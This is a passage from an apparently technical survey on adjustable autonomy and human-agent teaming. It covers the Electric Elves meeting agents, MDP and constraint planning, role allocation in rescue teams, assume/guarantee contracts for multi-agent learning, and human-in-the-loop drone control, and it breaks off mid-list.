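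For "ask for $T$ minutes, then decide", with decision qualities that don't change over time, the formula reduces to

$$EU_{H(T)A} = \int_0^T f(t)\,\bigl[Q_H - W(t)\bigr]\,dt + \Bigl(1 - \int_0^T f(t)\,dt\Bigr)\bigl[Q_A - W(T)\bigr].$$

Suppose Friday asks its researcher, five minutes before a meeting, whether they are coming. Scerri and colleagues report that researchers at their workstations took five minutes on average to reply. If the chance of a reply is the same at every moment, a reply comes within five minutes with probability $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.632. Let the researcher's decision be worth 10 and Friday's own guess 4. Waiting carries no penalty until the meeting is due to start, and a penalty of 2 per minute after that, because people are sitting in the room. Then H(5)A is worth 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 4 = 7.79.

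The alternatives depend on how Friday can reach the researcher. By handheld computer, the average reply took an hour. In this table, a fifteen-minute delay costs 1:

| Strategy | Researcher at a desk | Researcher on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 4 | 4 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 6.32 | −100.4 |
| Ask for five minutes, then decide | 7.79 | 4.48 |
| Ask for five minutes, delay the meeting, ask for fifteen more, then decide | 9.52 | 4.78 |

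The five-minute time-out is a reasonable strategy here because Friday's guess has some value. Now suppose the guess might cancel a meeting with the director, so its expected quality is −20. With the researcher at a desk, the value of the time-out strategy falls to −1.04, while the strategy with a delay is still worth 9.08. The first version couldn't make this comparison, so it used the same time-out whether a wrong guess was harmless or disastrous.

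### When to take control back, and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues prove general conditions for adding a step to a strategy. The agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds what the operator's better judgement would add. In the example, once the meeting is due to start, each further minute has an expected gain of 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 from a possible reply and a cost of 2, so Friday should decide. If the cost of the attendees' time were only 1 per minute, Friday should leave the decision with the researcher for as long as it takes, because the chance of a reply and the cost of each further minute stay the same, regardless of the total cost so far.

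A delay is worth making if it reduces the expected penalty for waiting by more than the penalty for the delay itself. Its value also depends on how fast the operator replies. With the numbers in the table, the delay gains 1.73 if replies take five minutes on average. It gains only 0.30 if they take an hour, because the extra time will probably pass without an answer, and just 0.03 if they take one minute, because the researcher will almost certainly have answered already.

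The best number of delays depends on the situation. Scerri and colleagues show that, for any number, some combination of reply times, decision quality and penalties for waiting makes exactly that many optimal. But the agent has to account for the annoyance each delay causes. Almost 50 five-minute delays add up to about four hours, and an agent that counted the annoyance of every change would have moved the meeting once.

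### How the Markov decision process picks a strategy

A researcher who leaves the office during those five minutes becomes much harder to reach, which changes the best strategy. Scerri and colleagues therefore put the four quantities into an MDP. For a meeting, the state includes the time relative to the meeting, the originally scheduled time, the researcher's location and any reply so far. Friday can ask, wait, delay the meeting by various lengths, cancel it, or announce that its researcher will or won't attend.

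The reward is the sum of several terms. It is higher if the meeting takes place, and higher still if the researcher attends. Making people wait in the room lowers it. Each change to the schedule also lowers it, by an amount that depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting is. A fourth change carries an infinite penalty, which in effect forbids it. Contacting someone by phone lowers the reward more than opening a dialog box on a screen.

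Standard value iteration then finds the best action in each state. It starts from the immediate rewards and repeatedly updates every state's value,

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr],$$

until the values settle. The action that achieves the maximum is the policy's choice for that state. One policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe is to ask if the researcher hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, to wait at the starting time, and to delay the meeting by fifteen minutes if there is still no sign of the researcher five minutes after that. Because the policy covers every location and time, it works like a large collection of strategies, and Friday switches between them as the researcher moves about.

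The model of each meeting has 2,800 states, few enough for a computer to solve it exactly and guarantee optimal value. A joint policy would require the operator to follow it, but this guarantee holds even if the researcher ignores the question, because the plan accounts for that possibility. The guarantee does depend on a good estimate of how often researchers ignore questions. The deployed version also assumed that any reply was correct. If a researcher asked for fifteen more minutes, for example, the model assumed the researcher would arrive on time for the new start.

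That last assumption is easy to doubt. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites disaster response simulations in which human advice sometimes made an agent team perform worse, so agents can neither accept nor reject such advice blindly. The expected-utility formula can account for fallible operators by setting $Q_H$ as low as the evidence suggests, but the meeting planner didn't use this option.

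The guarantee also covers only one Friday and one decision, so nine policies that are each optimal for one person's meeting may not be optimal for the office as a whole. A Friday doesn't predict what the other Fridays are likely to do, so it may interrupt its researcher about a meeting that another Friday is about to postpone. It also doesn't account for people taking longer to answer each question when they have many to answer. Scerri and colleagues leave both problems to future work and expect them to make the planning considerably harder.

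### Constraints that the researchers could add

Researchers knew things about themselves that the designers didn't, but few people can express such knowledge as transition probabilities. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) let them set constraints instead. They argued that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees that may go beyond what the agent calculates to be optimal. A researcher could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, require that the agent reach a state, or require an action. Some researchers forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Others knew they would always answer a question in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the start of a meeting, so they forbade every action except asking in those situations.

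A forbidding constraint means that the probability of ever violating it must be exactly zero. To enforce this, the planner replaces the single value of a state with three parts, $\langle F, N, U\rangle$. $F$ is a flag that marks whether the agent might violate a forbidding constraint from there, $N$ is the set of requirements that it is sure to meet, and $U$ is the ordinary expected reward. At each update:

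1. The planner sets the flag if the state or the chosen action is itself forbidden, or if any state that might come next already has the flag.
2. A requirement enters $N$ if the agent meets it immediately, or if it is in $N$ for every state that might come next.
3. When it compares actions, the planner prefers an unflagged one to a flagged one, then one that meets additional requirements, and only then one with a higher expected reward.

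Prohibitions therefore extend to earlier states and actions. If every action available to Friday at 11:45 carried some risk of a noon meeting, the 11:45 state would also be forbidden, as would every earlier action that might lead to it.

Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy from a given state has zero probability of violating a forbidding constraint if and only if that state has no flag. The proof is by induction on the smallest number of steps in which the policy could lead from a state to a violation. States at distance zero get the flag directly. A state at distance one could lead to one of those, so it gets the flag in the next update, and the same reasoning applies at every larger distance. States that cannot reach a violation lead only to other such states, so they never get the flag.

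A parallel result, with a shorter proof, covers required states and actions. If the agent might go round a loop any number of times before it meets a requirement, the planner counts the requirement as unmet, even if the agent is certain to meet it eventually. This is because there is no fixed number of steps within which the agent must meet it. If constraints conflict, the prohibition takes precedence, and the planner can warn the researcher about the conflict.

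These proofs are more robust than the optimality guarantee to errors in the model's probabilities, because the flags depend only on which transitions are possible. If the designers put the chance of a reply at 0.6 when it is really 0.4, the policy may no longer be the best one, but it still obeys every prohibition. The proofs can fail, however, if the model leaves out a possible transition. One Friday's MDP does not represent the choices of the other Fridays, so a ban on lunchtime meetings binds the researcher's own agent but can't stop a colleague's agent from proposing noon.

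Constraints can also do the team great harm, because they override expected reward however large the difference. If a researcher forbids Friday to do anything but ask, Friday is again following the strategy of waiting without limit. In the example above, this lowers the value from 9.52 to 6.32 when the researcher is at a desk. When the researcher is on a handheld, the value is −100.4, and the colleagues in the meeting room do most of the waiting.

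To measure the effect on planning, Scerri and colleagues combined all their users' constraints into a set of ten distinct ones and applied them to a version of the meeting problem with 2,760 states. The constraints removed 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.289 to 2.476. Planning took 28% less time, and 53% less on an enlarged version with 4,400 states. Many strategies still satisfied all ten constraints, and no single user was able or willing to supply that many, so most of the choice of strategy was still left to the planner.

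### Seven months in the office

Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The published counts of their meetings differ. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 230 were rescheduled automatically and 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 over the same seven months. They found that about half of most people's meetings were delayed or cancelled, and that the Friday agent usually made at least half of the delays on its own.

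The Electric Elves used auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each Friday agent submitted a bid with two values, one for whether its researcher was capable of presenting and one for whether the researcher was willing. The system picked the speaker in six of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list, and people decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. One auction closed with four of nine possible bids, and the winner of another had bid "willing but not capable".

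None of the four failures recurred after the planner replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a researcher a few minutes too early. People almost stopped sending emails to say they would be late. The group ordered so many lunches through the system that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers.

This evidence is encouraging, but it compares two periods in a single office, and the people who judged the system included those who had built it. Scerri and colleagues call the agents' decisions reasonable but not always optimal, and note that subjective feedback makes optimality hard to establish. The Travel Elves, a later offshoot for monitoring travel, went to the US defence research agency DARPA. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) report in *Beyond the elves* that things did not go exactly as planned there.

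### How much the numbers mattered

Scerri and colleagues also compared the planner's choices with the formula's predictions for a researcher who stays in one place. The first four columns of figures are expected utilities computed from the formula, and the last gives what the MDP policy actually did:

| Meeting and location | Decide at once | Ask, wait without limit | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide | MDP policy |
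|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | delay twice, ask, delay, decide |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | delay twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | ask, decide |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | delay twice, ask, decide |
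| Large, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | ask, decide |

The two agree closely except on the opening delays, which the simpler formula doesn't capture. The enormous negative numbers exaggerate how bad any meeting could be. They come from a waiting cost that grows exponentially, which Scerri and colleagues chose partly because it makes the mathematics cleaner. A much gentler waiting cost would still rule out waiting without limit in most of these cases, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shape of the cost curve.

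The formula suggested that a single strategy would be enough for the speaker auctions, where conditions hardly vary from week to week. The researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code for "wait for the team leader, then decide" and replayed three past auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the simpler code closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

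They then tested whether multi-step strategies matter outside this office, using randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When waiting costs rose very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When waiting costs rose fast, it was mostly to give that member a brief chance and then take control back. Longer strategies were worthwhile when costs rose at a moderate rate.

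As the penalty for rescheduling in the meeting planner's reward increased, Friday asked its researcher in more states at first, then in fewer. When the penalty is small, a mistaken delay does little harm, so Friday can act alone. When it is large, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. Asking is most useful in between, where Friday is unsure. Small changes to the weights used in the office made little difference to the policy, but with other weights a small change could alter it sharply, so an office with different priorities could not assume that approximate values would be good enough.

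### Poor plans and missing wishes

Better planning directly addresses the problem behind the two wrongly cancelled meetings. Everyone knew that cancelling the wrong meeting does harm, but the decision trees could not represent that harm, and the time-out forced a guess. A planner whose reward penalizes wrong cancellations, and which can delay a meeting instead, will ask for input and use delays before it risks cancelling the wrong one.

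Looking ahead would not by itself have prevented the meeting from being moved almost 50 times, although Scerri and colleagues treat this as a planning failure too. If the model has no penalty for delays, delaying again is never a mistake, and an optimal planner could have done exactly what the learned rule did. That rule came from one researcher's answers, which did not account for the other attendees' patience. The designers fixed this by adding a penalty for the attendees' annoyance and capping the number of delays, which they could do only after seeing the problem.

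Tambe's unwanted presentation is harder to classify. The right action was available, since Friday could have declined for him, but its few examples gave no sign that he would be unwilling this time. The later auctions made willingness an explicit part of each bid. An unwilling researcher's wish then becomes a hidden goal, unknown to the agent but included among the possibilities in its model, and a plan that waits for an answer has a good chance of revealing it. If no answer comes, Friday still has to guess, but with a better estimate of how bad a wrong guess would be.

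Users had other wishes that were never added to the list. Fridays posted their researchers' locations on a web page, which colleagues found handy, but some researchers felt that they had lost privacy. Some began arriving a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, includes privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. The meeting planner's reward has no term for either, so a policy could intrude on someone and still count as optimal. The constraints could not prevent the web page posts, because they restrict only the states and actions in the planner's model, and posting a location was not one of those actions.

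## Rescue teams whose members differ in capability

Each Friday agent in the Electric Elves planned for only one researcher. That doesn't suit a rescue team, because one member's role changes what all the others should do. An ambulance that drives to one burning building is unavailable for another. The members also have different strengths. A drone can find a victim but can't carry one, and an operator may be good at steering drones but poor at driving ground robots.

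Role allocation is the choice of who does what in a team. A planner can prove that an allocation is optimal, but only if the designer first fixes nearly everything else about how the team behaves. Most planners for larger and more varied teams now learn by trial and error in simulation, without that proof.

### A fixed plan with the roles left open

Nair and Tambe (2011), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, start from a plan a person has written for the whole team. The plan lists the sub-teams and their roles, breaks the mission into subplans, and assigns a sub-team to each. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents carry out the plan. They store simple facts, such as "the last scout has crashed", and pick the subplan that fits those facts. A shared teamwork program makes the agents tell each other when a subplan has succeeded or failed. A rule from STEAM, Tambe's earlier system,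 replaces a lost member whose role was critical. The designer still has to decide which member takes which role at the start.

The first example is a team of six identical helicopters that must carry cargo through enemy territory by one of three routes. Scouts fly ahead to make a route safe, and the transports wait at the base until one is clear. The enemy may shoot scouts down, though scouts are safer in larger groups. If the last scout crashes, a transport can take its place, but that transport then delivers no cargo. The transports may also fail to notice that a scout has crashed. The mission may fail if there are too few scouts, but each additional scout leaves one fewer transport to carry cargo. The six helicopters can be divided among three scouting teams and a transport team in 84 ways.

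Nair and Tambe use the role-based multiagent team decision problem (RMTDP), a Dec-POMDP that separates the action of taking a role from the actions that carry it out. The state includes each member's current role, which limits what the member can do next. For instance, a scout can only fly forward, while a transport can also wait.

The separation doesn't make planning easier in the worst case. Finding the best joint policy is still NEXP-complete, even if the designer fixes how every role behaves and leaves open only who takes which role at each step. Nair and Tambe prove this by turning each action of an ordinary team problem into a role whose only behaviour is that action, so that choosing roles at each step is as hard as choosing actions. They therefore also fix the rule for replacing lost members, and search only for the best allocation.

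To evaluate an allocation, the planner works through every possible course of events and weights each by its probability. If it treats every history of observations separately, the time grows as $|S|^2\,|\Omega|^{h+1}$, where $\Omega$ is the set of joint observations. But a BDI agent doesn't act on its whole history. A transport needs to know whether the last scout has crashed, and not when or in what order the scouts were lost. Nair and Tambe therefore merge all the histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs. Apart from the small cost of updating those beliefs, the time then grows as

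$$|S|^2\,|\Omega|\,\bigl(|\Psi_1| \cdots |\Psi_n|\bigr)\,h,$$

where $|\Psi_i|$ is the largest number of different belief sets that member $i$ can have at any step. The horizon $h$ is no longer an exponent. With seven helicopters, this evaluation was 12 times as fast, and it gives the same values.

### Discarding allocations without losing the best one

Evaluating every allocation is feasible for six helicopters but soon becomes slow. Ten helicopters have 286 allocations, and a rescue problem with five fire engines, five ambulances and five trapped civilians has more than 800,000. Nair and Tambe avoid most of this work with branch and bound, a standard search method that discards whole groups of candidates at once:

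1. Group the allocations by the number of scouts. With six helicopters, there are three allocations with one scout, since it can take any of the three routes, and six with two scouts.
2. For each group, compute an upper bound on the value of its allocations.
3. Evaluate every allocation in the group with the highest bound.
4. Discard all groups whose bound is below the best value found so far, then move to the next remaining group.

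In the worked example, the best allocation with a single scout is worth about 1,500, which immediately rules out 65 of the 84 allocations. The group of allocations with two scouts has a bound of 3,420. The best allocation in that group, with two scouts on the first route and four transports, rules out all the remaining allocations. Finding the best of the 84 takes nine full evaluations.

This works only if the upper bounds are correct. To compute them, Nair and Tambe split the mission into phases. The scouting phase comes first, and then the transports fly while any remaining scouts finish their own journey. The argument has four steps:

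1. The team's reward is the sum of what it earns in each phase, so the value of an allocation is the sum of the expected rewards from its phases.
2. The expected reward from a phase depends on how the previous phase ended. An average over these starting points can't be higher than the value from the most favourable one.
3. For each phase, the planner finds the highest value over all the allocations in the group and all the starting points they could produce.
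4. The sum of these maxima is therefore at least as high as the value of any allocation in the group.

In symbols, for a group $G$ of allocations,

$$\max_{\pi \in G} V_\pi \;\le\; \sum_i \; \max_{\pi \in G,\; s \in S_i} V_i(s,\pi),$$

where $V_i$ is the expected reward from phase $i$ and $S_i$ is the set of its possible starting points.

The bound is often too high, because one allocation may be best for scouting and another for transport. This slows the search but can't make the planner discard the best allocation. If the bounds are too high to rule out any allocation, the search takes as long as checking them all, up to a constant factor.

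Nair and Tambe also computed the bounds as if no helicopter ever crashed. With ten helicopters, this made the search a further 47 times faster. Bounds computed this way are valid only if a crash never improves the team's expected score. They expect this to hold in most domains, but a designer has to check it.

The search therefore guarantees the best starting allocation only for a given plan, replacement rule and model. It won't find a better plan that uses a different replacement rule, if one exists. The method also relies on all members being in the same phase at the same time. At the start of a phase, the planner ignores differences in what members have seen, because the teamwork program tells everyone when a new phase begins. An operator who misses that message may still be waiting at the base when the planner assumes everyone is flying.

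### Comparing the planner with three people

In the helicopter tests, a scout had a 10% chance per step of crashing on the longest route, 15% on the middle one and 20% on the shortest. Nair and Tambe compared their planner with two simpler methods. One ignored crashes and sent a single scout down the shortest route. The other allowed for crashes but assumed that every helicopter could see everything, and it sent two scouts down the safest route. Their planner sent two scouts down the safest route and a third down the middle one, in case the transports failed to notice that the first two had crashed. It brought more transports to their destination than either simpler method.

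The planner's choice performed as well as it did with the correct rate when the model's crash rate for the longest route was between 15% too low and 10% too high. When the rate was off by 25%, an average of 2.55 transports arrived, still more than the 2.00 from the method that ignored crashes.

The second set of tests used RoboCupRescue, a simulator of city disasters from a robotics competition. Two buildings containing a total of five civilians are on fire. Five fire engines at three stations have to put out the fires before ambulances can rescue anyone. The number of civilians in each building is unknown until the fire engines arrive and report it. The planner must therefore choose where to send the engines and how to divide the five ambulances for each possible report.

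Nair and Tambe asked three researchers who knew the simulator to solve the same problem, with no time limit. They also tested the model that assumes everybody sees everything, and the team's own entry from the 2001 competition, which had finished third. In one setting, the larger group of civilians was at fire 1 in 80% of cases. These were the allocations when four civilians turned out to be at fire 1 and one at fire 2:

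| Allocation by | Engines to fires 1 and 2 | Ambulances to fires 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Persons 1 and 2, model with full sight | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Person 3 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Competition entry | 3 and 2 | 0 and 5 |

All three people matched the number of ambulances to the number of civilians, but a single ambulance couldn't save the civilian at fire 2. Person 3 also sent only one engine there, and the building burned down. Over twenty runs of this setting, an average of 1.54 civilians died with the full model's allocation, compared with 1.98 with the allocation from the model with full sight and 3.52 with the competition entry's.

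The advantage was smaller when the civilians were spread more evenly. An average of 1.95 civilians died with the full model and 2.55 with person 2's allocation, while person 3 came close to the model. The differences in deaths between the model and the people were statistically significant in both settings. But the test involved only three people, and Nair and Tambe chose the uneven setting because it is hard for humans to reason about. They conclude only that their planner performs at about the level of a human expert.

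Errors in the model also hurt the planner's performance more here. When the model's estimate of the chance that a fire would spread was at least 20% too high, the planner concentrated the engines on one fire, and as many civilians died as with the competition entry.

People took part in this test only as planners. The simulated engines and ambulances went wherever they were sent, so the test did not measure how well a real crew would follow an allocation.

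### Separate capabilities, and learning without a proof

In *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams*, Wu, Ghadami and colleagues (2022) allow team members to differ much more than the helicopters, which are identical, or the fire engines, which differ only in where they start. They extend their earlier model, the heterogeneous teaming Dec-POMDP (HT Dec-POMDP), in which every member has separate levels of ability for each kind of task, for sensing and for communication. A member may fight fires well but sense poorly, or fight fires poorly but report very reliably.

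These levels determine the probabilities in the model. Greater ability at a task makes progress more likely, and better sensing makes observations more accurate. The reliability of messages enters through an extra factor in the belief update:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; I(m \mid s',\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o})\; O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, b(s).$$

The last two parts are the usual update for an action and an observation. The new factor, $I$, is the probability of receiving the information $m$ from the others if the state is $s'$. In the earlier example, a sensor reading raised the belief that a task was hard from 0.3 to 0.79. If a teammate then reports that the task is hard, the belief rises to 0.94 if that teammate's reports are right eight times in ten, but only to 0.85 if they are right six times in ten.

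The newer version, the HTLM Dec-POMDP, adds load management (LM). Members can choose to idle to save strength for an emergency. Wu and colleagues note that constant activity is especially harmful for human members. The reward has a large part for completing tasks and a smaller part for managing load, which rewards idling and penalizes taking on a task far below a member's ability or moving to another site.

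Each member calculates this reward from its own beliefs, because no central authority knows the true state of the fires. Members can also have different reward functions. One might count a task as finished when it is 70% sure and another only when it is 95% sure, or one might be more reluctant to travel. Separate reward functions are a natural way to represent human preferences, but without a shared reward, a joint policy has no single score to optimize, so a guarantee of optimal value no longer has a clear meaning.

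Wu and colleagues don't try to prove optimality. They use deep Q-learning, in which each member trains a neural network to estimate $Q(k,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ when its knowledge is $k$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its knowledge consists of its current beliefs and its previous assignment. After each simulated step, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(k',a'),$$

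where $r$ is the reward just received, $k'$ is the new knowledge, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. For one decision-maker with a small table of states, this kind of update converges to the optimal values under standard conditions. That proof does not cover a neural network, or several members who keep changing their behaviour while the others learn.

In return, the method needs only a small network. In the test problem, five members respond to two disaster sites, each with a fire and people to rescue. Each of the four tasks has five levels of severity, which gives 625 combinations, but the network has only 26 inputs and six outputs. The numbers of inputs and outputs grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

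Rescue at a site depends on firefighting, because nobody can be rescued while the fire there is above level 2. Team members differ in their ability at these two tasks. One has a firefighting level of 3 and a rescue level of 1, while another has levels of 0 and 1. All members have the same sensing and communication levels and the same reward function. The test therefore covers differences in task ability but not in perception or preference, although the model can represent both.

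Wu and colleagues ran 500 simulated operations of 30 steps for each setting. With a reward for idling, the team left about 71% of its capability unused, compared with 2.5% without one. The team finished just as quickly with the reward as without it, unless the penalty for moving between sites was so high that members stayed where they were. The 71% probably overstates how much effort was spare during the emergency, because members also idle once all the tasks are done.

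Wu and colleagues then measured how important each member was, based on how much of its ability it used and how often the team worked on that kind of task. In one team, two members had identical abilities, yet one scored 16.75 and the other 2.58. During training, the team had come to divide the work so that the first did most of it. The team finished as quickly as before when its least important member was kept idle, but failed to finish within 30 steps when the most important one was, even though an equally capable member was available. The members had learned to rely on a particular teammate, and they didn't adapt without more training. If that teammate were an operator who took a break, the team could fail in the same way.

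In *Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements*, Lee and Ornik (2026) study teams in which scouts can find out which skill a task needs and other members have the skills to complete it. They call an optimal solution intractable and train a neural network instead. Without a proof of how good the learned plans are, they divide the time their team takes by the time needed by an oracle, a planner that knows everything in advance. On two outdoor maps with 180 test problems each, this ratio was 17% and 20% lower than for the best alternative method. The ratio is a useful measure of regret, but it is an average over the tested problems and does not limit how badly the team might do on a new one.

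### Asking an operator who may be busy

CommHG, the learning method of Yuan and colleagues, explicitly includes human operators, who sit at a station and take control of one robot at a time. Under human control, a drone flies at 25 metres per second instead of 18, and a ground robot moves at 8 instead of 5. Human control also makes breakdowns less likely. But operators specialize, so a drone specialist takes almost twice as long to complete work with a ground robot as with a drone. Robots can also work alone, so each must decide whether to wait for help or choose a task it can manage without any.

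That decision depends on whether an operator is free, and a robot's information may be out of date. Each robot therefore keeps a graph of the people, robots and tasks it has received information about, with the age of each piece of information. If it has no report from a teammate, it leaves that teammate out of the calculation. The robot can also send an operator a query, and the reply states how busy the operator is and may add one piece of news about a task. A query uses 32 bytes of the robot's 192-byte allowance for messages, and the reply competes with the operator's control commands, so too many queries can delay the operator's help.

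Yuan and colleagues describe a typical case in which a robot plans a difficult task because its last report showed that an operator was free. When no help arrives, the robot sends a query and learns that the operator is busy with another robot. It then switches to a task it can complete alone.

All members learn together in simulation. During training, a separate network called the critic sees the full state and estimates how well the team is doing, but in the field each member uses only its own information. Yuan and colleagues measure performance as the share of the mission's total value that the team completes,

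$$\frac{\sum_{j \in C} v_j\, \ell_j}{\sum_{j} v_j},$$

where $C$ is the set of completed tasks, $v_j$ is the value of task $j$, and $\ell_j$ is 1 for work finished by its deadline and shrinks towards zero after that.

They tested three sizes of mission, averaging over ten training runs:

| Mission | Robots | Operators | Tasks | Result for CommHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 2 | 22 | behind ATA-HRL, an earlier method for such teams |
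| Medium | 8 | 3 | 56 | ahead of all five alternatives |
| Large | 16 | 6 | 112 | about 10 percentage points ahead of the best alternative |

On the medium mission, they also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When 30% of communication was unavailable or late, a version whose graph ignored whether reports had arrived scored about 22 points below the full method. A version without queries also did worse, and the gap grew as communication became less reliable. The queries therefore seem to help, although the team gets no direct reward for sending them.

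The operators in these experiments are simulated and share one policy, trained on the same team reward as the robots, so they have no goals of their own. They also don't choose whether to reply to a query, so they never ignore a question or resent an interruption. The robots learned when a question is worth asking by working with these simulated operators, and Yuan and colleagues do not test whether this learning carries over to people.

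There is no proof about the value of the learned policies, but the simulator enforces some rules whatever the policies choose: two robots can't own the same task, an operator controls at most one robot, and a robot has at most one operator.

### Splitting a mission into contracts

A team can combine learning with a proof if each member learns only its own part and the proof covers how the parts fit together. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) develops this idea using contracts that set out what each member may assume about the rest of the team and what it must achieve in return. The work involves no human members, but a contract doesn't depend on whether a human or an autonomous agent fulfils it.

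The designer first describes the mission as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by events. In a simple rescue, the events might be "fire out", "civilians freed" and "patients in hospital". The designer also sets a required probability of reaching the final state.

An algorithm then gives every event its own three-state automaton. The event is *armed* if the mission may still need it, *active* if it can happen now, and *resolved* if the mission can no longer need it. For example, "civilians freed" is armed until the fire is out, then active until the civilians are free, and then resolved. If the same kind of event occurs twice in a mission, each occurrence gets its own automaton, so different members can take them.

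Klukas and Neary prove that these small automata together behave exactly like the original:

1. Each state of the mission corresponds to a list that shows whether each event is armed, active or resolved.
2. No two states have the same list. In every unfinished state at least one event is active, and that event is active in no other state.
3. An event can occur in the combined automata only when its own automaton is active, which is exactly when the original allows it. All the small automata that it affects then update together.
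4. Both versions start in the same state and allow the same events at every point, so they always stay in step.

The theorem requires that the final state be reachable from every other state, so a state such as "the building has collapsed with people inside" can't appear in the diagram. The method instead treats such a collapse as a failure to complete an event, which lowers that event's probability of success.

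A contract for an event specifies a time limit, a required probability of success, and a rule for choosing the next event. A member satisfies it by completing the event in time with at least that probability, from every situation in which the event might begin. Because the requirements apply to each event separately, members who satisfy their own contracts also satisfy the combined contract, provided that the combined assignment is feasible. An assignment that requires one person to hold two distant doors open at once, for example, is not feasible.

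The local probabilities lead to a guarantee for the whole mission. Suppose that the three rescue events must happen in order and each contract requires a success probability of 0.97:

1. The fire crew puts out the fire in time with probability at least 0.97.
2. If it succeeds, the situation is one of those that the next contract covers.
3. That contract holds from every such situation, so the next member succeeds with probability at least 0.97, however the fire went out. The same applies to the last event.
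4. The mission therefore succeeds with probability at least $0.97^3$, or about 0.91.

The requirements can differ between members. If the mission needs 0.9 overall and two members can reach 0.99, then 0.92 is enough for the third. Klukas and Neary's training method, IHA-MARL, uses this flexibility to assign a member to each event and set the requirements so that the members need as little further improvement as possible. It then trains those who fall short, measures their success again, and recalculates the assignments and requirements. If a member can't learn to handle its event, the method reassigns the event to another member.

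They demonstrate this with a maze in which a chess king, knight and rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each piece moves as it does in chess. After about 940,000 training steps, the king still succeeded in only 1% of attempts to press one of the plates. The method switched to a different route through the maze and later gave two of the plates on that route to the knight. By the end, every policy in use succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the team completed the maze in the one run they recorded.

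On three other test problems, two with buttons and one with two cooks in a kitchen, IHA-MARL reached 100% success in all five training runs. The comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long in short timing tests. Contracts may account for only part of this difference, because the comparison methods train neural networks while IHA-MARL fills in a table.

The proof depends on success rates that the experiments only estimate. Klukas and Neary test each learned policy 128 times. If all 128 attempts succeed, a standard statistical bound puts the true rate above 0.97 with 95% confidence. But this rate is an average over the starting situations in the test, while a contract requires the rate to hold in the worst one. Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified. The team's target in the reported runs was also a fraction of the best possible discounted score, not a probability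 that the mission succeeds.

An operator could hold a contract in such a team, since it doesn't matter how a member completes an event. But someone would have to show that the operator succeeds often enough and fast enough from every starting situation, which is much harder to test with a person than with a program. The proof also assumes that members with no current task do nothing that affects the others. An operator who intervenes without a current task breaks that assumption, even if every contract holds when tested alone.

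The team also works on only one event at a time. If two buildings were on fire, the second would burn until the first event was complete, even if another crew was available. Klukas and Neary leave parallel work and interference between teammates to future research.

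## Drones and vehicles that hand control to a person

A contract for a whole team needs a success rate for every member, including the operator. Researchers who study a single agent and its operator can look at the operator more closely, and they have proved two kinds of result. Some treat the operator's skill and habits as known probabilities and compute how well the best plan will do. Others assume the operator's responses are unknown at the start and prove that the vehicle eventually learns how much supervision each action needs.

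Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues took the first approach with a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015), with a journal version titled *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016). One of their motivating cases was a Global Hawk drone accident. The operator told the drone to taxi at 6 knots, but the mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots and it ran off the runway.

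### Checking every course of a mission

In this scenario, a drone photographs places along a road network. The drone flies itself, and the operator steers the camera and judges the pictures. If a picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. At three checkpoints, the operator also picks the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone.

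Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability or average of an outcome over every course of events that a model allows, whereas a simulation only samples some of them. Feng and colleagues used a program called PRISM. The method has five steps:

1. Model the operator as a Markov chain. The chance of a good picture depends on workload, which is low or high with equal probability. After a set number of pictures, fatigue multiplies that chance by a factor $f$. At a checkpoint, the operator picks each road with a fixed probability.
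2. Model the drone as an MDP. It has 63 states: six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points on the roads. The drone's choices remain open.
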